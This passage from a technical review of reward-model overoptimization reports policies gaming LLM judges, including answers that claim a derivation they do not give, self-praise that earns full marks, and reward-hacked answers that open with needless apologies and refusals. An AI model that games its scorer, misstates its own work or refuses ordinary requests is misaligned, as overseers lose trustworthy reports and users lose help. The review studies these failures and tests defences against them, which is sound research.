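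| Method | Peak at d = | Gain at the peak | Gain is back to zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 4 times the peak's KL |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β exp(α/β − 1) | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

The peak for reinforcement learning is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from about 20 nats to 7.4 nats.

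Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning takes more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve answers and to make them worse, so a KL limit that is safe for one method doesn't apply to the other. Larger policies gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

Direct alignment methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

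The gold-model design can't show whether a moral scorer tracks morality, because the gold model would be another moral scorer. It can test whether one scorer remains a good proxy for another under optimization. For example, researchers could use GPT-5 as the gold model for the small judge that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate it, and measure when optimizing against that judge stops raising GPT-5's score. This test would not detect errors that the two models share.

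### How much the training data can support

The 2022 curves don't give a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. In their model, the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

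where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. There are two limits because a policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), and because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contains no information about the quality of any other response.

Extra data therefore raises the data limit very slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. In practice, the KL budget should grow with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

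The experiment tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It measured the best gold score each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57% for M itself. But log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't distinguish the two logarithmic rules. The results for the larger proxies fit √(log M) better when the labels were free of noise. With noisy labels, the fits were slightly worse, at about 95% to 96%.

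These results refine the 2022 laws but don't replace them, because they describe how high quality peaks, not how fast it falls afterward. In the team's proofs, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, so the gain levels off and never declines. The experiments also used no human preferences and didn't train a policy.

For moral scorers, p is the worrying term, because comparisons about white lies provide little information about end-of-life care. With 3,000 expert comparisons and p = 0.01, the data limit is log 61, or 4.1 nats, roughly the KL divergence of best-of-170 selection. Nobody has measured p for moral data, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests small expert datasets support only mild optimization.

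### How policies exploit a judge's biases

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. In this model, reward hacking happens when training raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. The parts normally can't be observed separately, so the researchers added a bias of their own. One LLM judge graded answers normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tried each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one.

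The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers have the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. On the instruction data, self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53 and the policy began exploiting it at step 478, while favored words had a ratio of 1.09 and the policy began exploiting them at step 116.

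This makes validation on ordinary text less reliable, because the features that make a flawed scorer look accurate on that text are also the ones a policy tends to learn quickly.

Training with the self-praise bonus also lowered performance on a medical benchmark. The untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained with the normal judge scored 47.4, and the model trained with the bonus scored 36.1. The normal judge is itself an LLM with biases, so the experiment isolates the effect of the added bias but doesn't measure true quality.

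Policies also learn to praise themselves without an artificial bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer scientific questions against a rubric. In one condition, the model first imitated answers from a teacher instructed to maximize the rubric score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for mentions of the rubric or claims about their own quality. In one answer to a physics problem, the model claimed to give a full derivation but did not, and the answer received full marks. An answer from a differently trained model included actual formulas and received 0.648.

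The researchers regraded the flagged answers with the same judge, instructing it not to credit mere claims. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Imitation alone had reached at most 0.416 on this benchmark, so if both figures describe the same model, regrading erased the entire gain from reinforcement learning. In the other condition, where the model first learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on its own answers, the score barely changed (0.894 to 0.889).

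This trick would be harder for a moral judge to detect. A missing formula is easy to spot, but the sentence "I have weighed everyone's interests" may be a fair summary of careful reasoning or a substitute for it.

Another exploit resembles moral caution. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of reward-hacked answers that begin with "I'm sorry" and a refusal, and calls one of them overly cautious. If the good answers to harmful requests in a reward model's training data contain apologies, the reward model can learn to favor them, and a policy can then apologize unnecessarily. The examples don't establish how common this behavior is.

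Longer conversations don't prevent exploitation either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy exchanged up to four replies with a simulated patient, and its reward was the average score of its replies. The policy learned some of the same tricks as in single replies, such as asking several questions at once.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

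Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated a judge's mistakes from the rubric's omissions. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers.

On ordinary medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1%. The team then compared checkpoints 25 steps apart to find criteria for which each judge had just started giving credit. The whole panel rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits, by weight, early in training and 65% later. For the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Agreement on ordinary answers therefore ranked the judges correctly but greatly understated how often the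 weak one would give credit wrongly.

The mistakes were of three kinds, in similar proportions for both judges. A judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied the required content without stating it, or when it addressed the right topic without making the required point. All three mistakes are easy to make with moral criteria. For example, a judge could credit an answer with explaining why honesty outweighs kindness, or the reverse, when the answer only mentions both.

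Using a stronger judge didn't correct the rubric's flaws. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something in the answer.

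The MoReBench reward described earlier is better balanced, but it still can't penalize a fault that no expert listed.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages several scorers, takes the lowest score, or penalizes answers on which they disagree. If each of m scorers has error variance σ² and their errors correlate at ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With ρ = 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5σ². *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, ensembles reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

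On cultural questions, ρ is probably high. All six scorers that Ghate and colleagues tested favored secular answers, so averaging them would keep that preference. Combining scorers built on different base models should help somewhat, because Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma reward models lean in different directions. Labels from different populations would help more. For moral scores, penalizing disagreement among scorers would push a policy toward bland answers wherever people's values differ.

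### KL penalties and early stopping

In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues measured no improvement in the gold score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result for medical rubrics, where a strong enough penalty restored answer quality only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model. The same objection applies to using a KL penalty when optimizing for moral scores.

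Early stopping requires a signal that the score itself doesn't provide. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers y, and calculate the average per token of

log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt, rubric)

This gap approaches zero as what the policy writes without seeing the rubric becomes closer to what it would write with the rubric. Within each of four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of the run, or nearly, so a developer relying on it would not have known to stop.

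However, the signal tracks how well a policy satisfies the rubric. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, although the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model. A moral version would likewise show when a policy had learned a rubric, but not whether its judgment had improved. The team ran each configuration only once, so the timing might also vary between runs.

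Stopping early sometimes helps little. In repeated medical runs from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a measure of appropriate advice fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

### Rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing whenever that criterion is removed, while an answer that is better on many criteria keeps most of its advantage.

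For a policy with 8 billion parameters, dropping half the criteria raised a stronger judge's late-training scores from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on scientific ones. Scores still declined, but more slowly. On the scientific questions, they fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peak medical scores with and without dropout were almost identical (31.5 and 31.2), so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout on those questions. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than dropping none.

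Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when one is removed the policy can still earn credit from the other. Removing similar criteria together gave better results at every model size. For Kaleido, this would mean removing honesty and the duty to tell the truth together.

Unlike most medical criteria, moral considerations often conflict. In the earlier example of the lie that protects a friend's feelings, Kaleido's verdict was −0.37. Dropping the duty to tell the truth, which contributed −0.72, changes the verdict to +0.35. Training would then reward the policy for lying on some steps and for honesty on others. These reversals tend to average out, but they add noise. Dropout is better suited to MoReBench because most of the criteria in its rubrics, about 23 per scenario, can be met together.

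### Protocol-level rubrics

When a rubric adds up scores on separate criteria, an answer can make up for one serious omission with several easy points. In one example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A dimension earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria and doesn't trigger a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care. If the criteria in a dimension hold independently with probabilities pⱼ, improving criterion i is worth

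(the dimension's share of the total weight) × (the product of all the other pⱼ)

so an isolated easy point earns little. The table shows results for a policy of 4 billion parameters. Coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians. An LLM graded both.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
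| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing how the reward combines criteria recovered over a third of the loss, while halving the maximum answer length recovered almost none. This suggests that long answers are a symptom rather than the main cause. But a single overall score did as well as ProRubric in medicine, and every trained policy in the table gave less appropriate advice than the untrained model. Fine-tuning on example answers, with no score to optimize, reached 66.3.

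Grouping moral scores would stop a policy from offsetting a rights violation with polite phrases. It would also build in the assumption that no amount of benefit makes up for a broken duty, which a deontologist may welcome but many utilitarians would reject. If two duties in one group conflict, no answer can satisfy both, so the group never earns credit and the policy learns nothing from it.

### Requiring quoted evidence

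For their final evaluation, Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini quote the passage that satisfied each content criterion, then checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. Graded this way, models prepared by imitation still scored 0.682 and 0.815 on the scientific questions, depending on model size. The fall to 0.404 on regrading is therefore not a general estimate of how much such training inflates scores.

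A quotation proves that an answer contains certain words, not that they are true or sufficient. In a moral answer, it could confirm that the friend's right to the truth was mentioned, but not that the answer gave it reasonable weight. The team used this grading to evaluate finished models, so it's unclear how reliable it would remain as a training reward.

### Refreshing the scorer

A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on, so one remedy is to keep training it on the policy's new outputs. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this with little compute in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their reward model also takes the policy's internal activations as input. After each policy update, they use the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt as a new preference pair and retrain a small part of the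 reward model on it.

The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. The policies' win rates on a chat benchmark were also 5 to 8 percentage points higher than those of policies trained with a fixed reward model. But the new labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if it wrongly ranks an apology highest, the update again treats the apology as the better answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a policy and its evaluator can converge on shared blind spots.

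*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* adds a penalty for each exploit discovered during training instead of retraining the reward model. Scores on a separate benchmark stayed high, but the reward model itself remained easy to game, so the method depends on finding each new exploit.

Fresh human labels would avoid the circularity, but they are expensive when people disagree. If each rater has an 80% chance of giving the answer most people would give, a majority of seven raters matches that answer over 95% of the time. If the chance is 60%, reaching 95% takes about 65 raters. On contested moral questions, the labels would also record only what the majority thinks.

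### Repeating the validity tests under pressure

No countermeasure makes a score safe to optimize, so a developer needs to know how much optimization a particular moral scorer can undergo before it stops being valid. The following procedure checks this by repeating the standard validity tests on optimized outputs.

To vary the optimization pressure, testers should collect answers from the starting model and from best-of-4, best-of-16, best-of-64 and best-of-256 selection. The four selection levels correspond to KL divergences from the starting model of about 0.6, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 nats. If the developer plans to use reinforcement learning, testers should also include several checkpoints from a trial run. The highest level of pressure tested should exceed the total planned, including any earlier filtering with the same scorer.

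**Human ratings can test convergent validity.** At each optimization level, people would rate about 200 answers without seeing the scores. The average rating matters more than the correlation between ratings and scores, which can fall simply because optimized answers are more alike. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference in average rating between two levels has a standard error of 0.1. In the earlier example where 1% of answers moralized, this sample would clearly show the drop from +0.33 at 10 candidates to −0.23 at 100, but not the smaller drop to +0.22 at 30.

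One way to test discriminant validity is to have the raters also judge qualities that the score isn't supposed to measure, such as politeness and confidence. If the score rises along with these while ratings of honesty stay flat, it is no longer measuring honesty. Another way is to edit optimized answers and score them again. Adding an apology, a "must" or a claim of fairness shouldn't change the honesty score, but making a true statement false should lower it.

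Researchers can test measurement invariance by repeating the ratings in each relevant language and community. For each group, they can calculate the average difference between the score and the human rating, then check whether the gap between groups widens as optimization pressure increases. This requires putting the groups' ratings on a common scale, perhaps with a set of clear cases that all groups judge alike.

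The limit should be the highest level at which ratings are still improving and no group is losing out. It should then be checked again with new prompts and new raters, because choosing the best of 20 checkpoints by their ratings is itself a mild form of optimization.

Parts of this procedure have precedents, while the extensions in the last column are proposals:

| Test | Closest precedent | Proposed extension |
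|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues regraded answers throughout training with stronger LLM judges. Pyatkin and colleagues had people rate questions optimized against Delphi. | Human ratings of moral answers at every level |
| Discriminant | Mahmoud and colleagues compared five qualities before and after training. | Separate ratings of several moral values at every level |
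| Edited answers | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how edits changed the reward before training. | The same edits on optimized moral answers |
| Invariance | Zhang and colleagues compared reward model scores for the same content across ten languages. | The same comparison on optimized answers, with raters from each group |

The edits are the easiest place to start because they don't require a training run. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the medical reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. From these two numbers, a developer could have predicted much of what the policy later learned.
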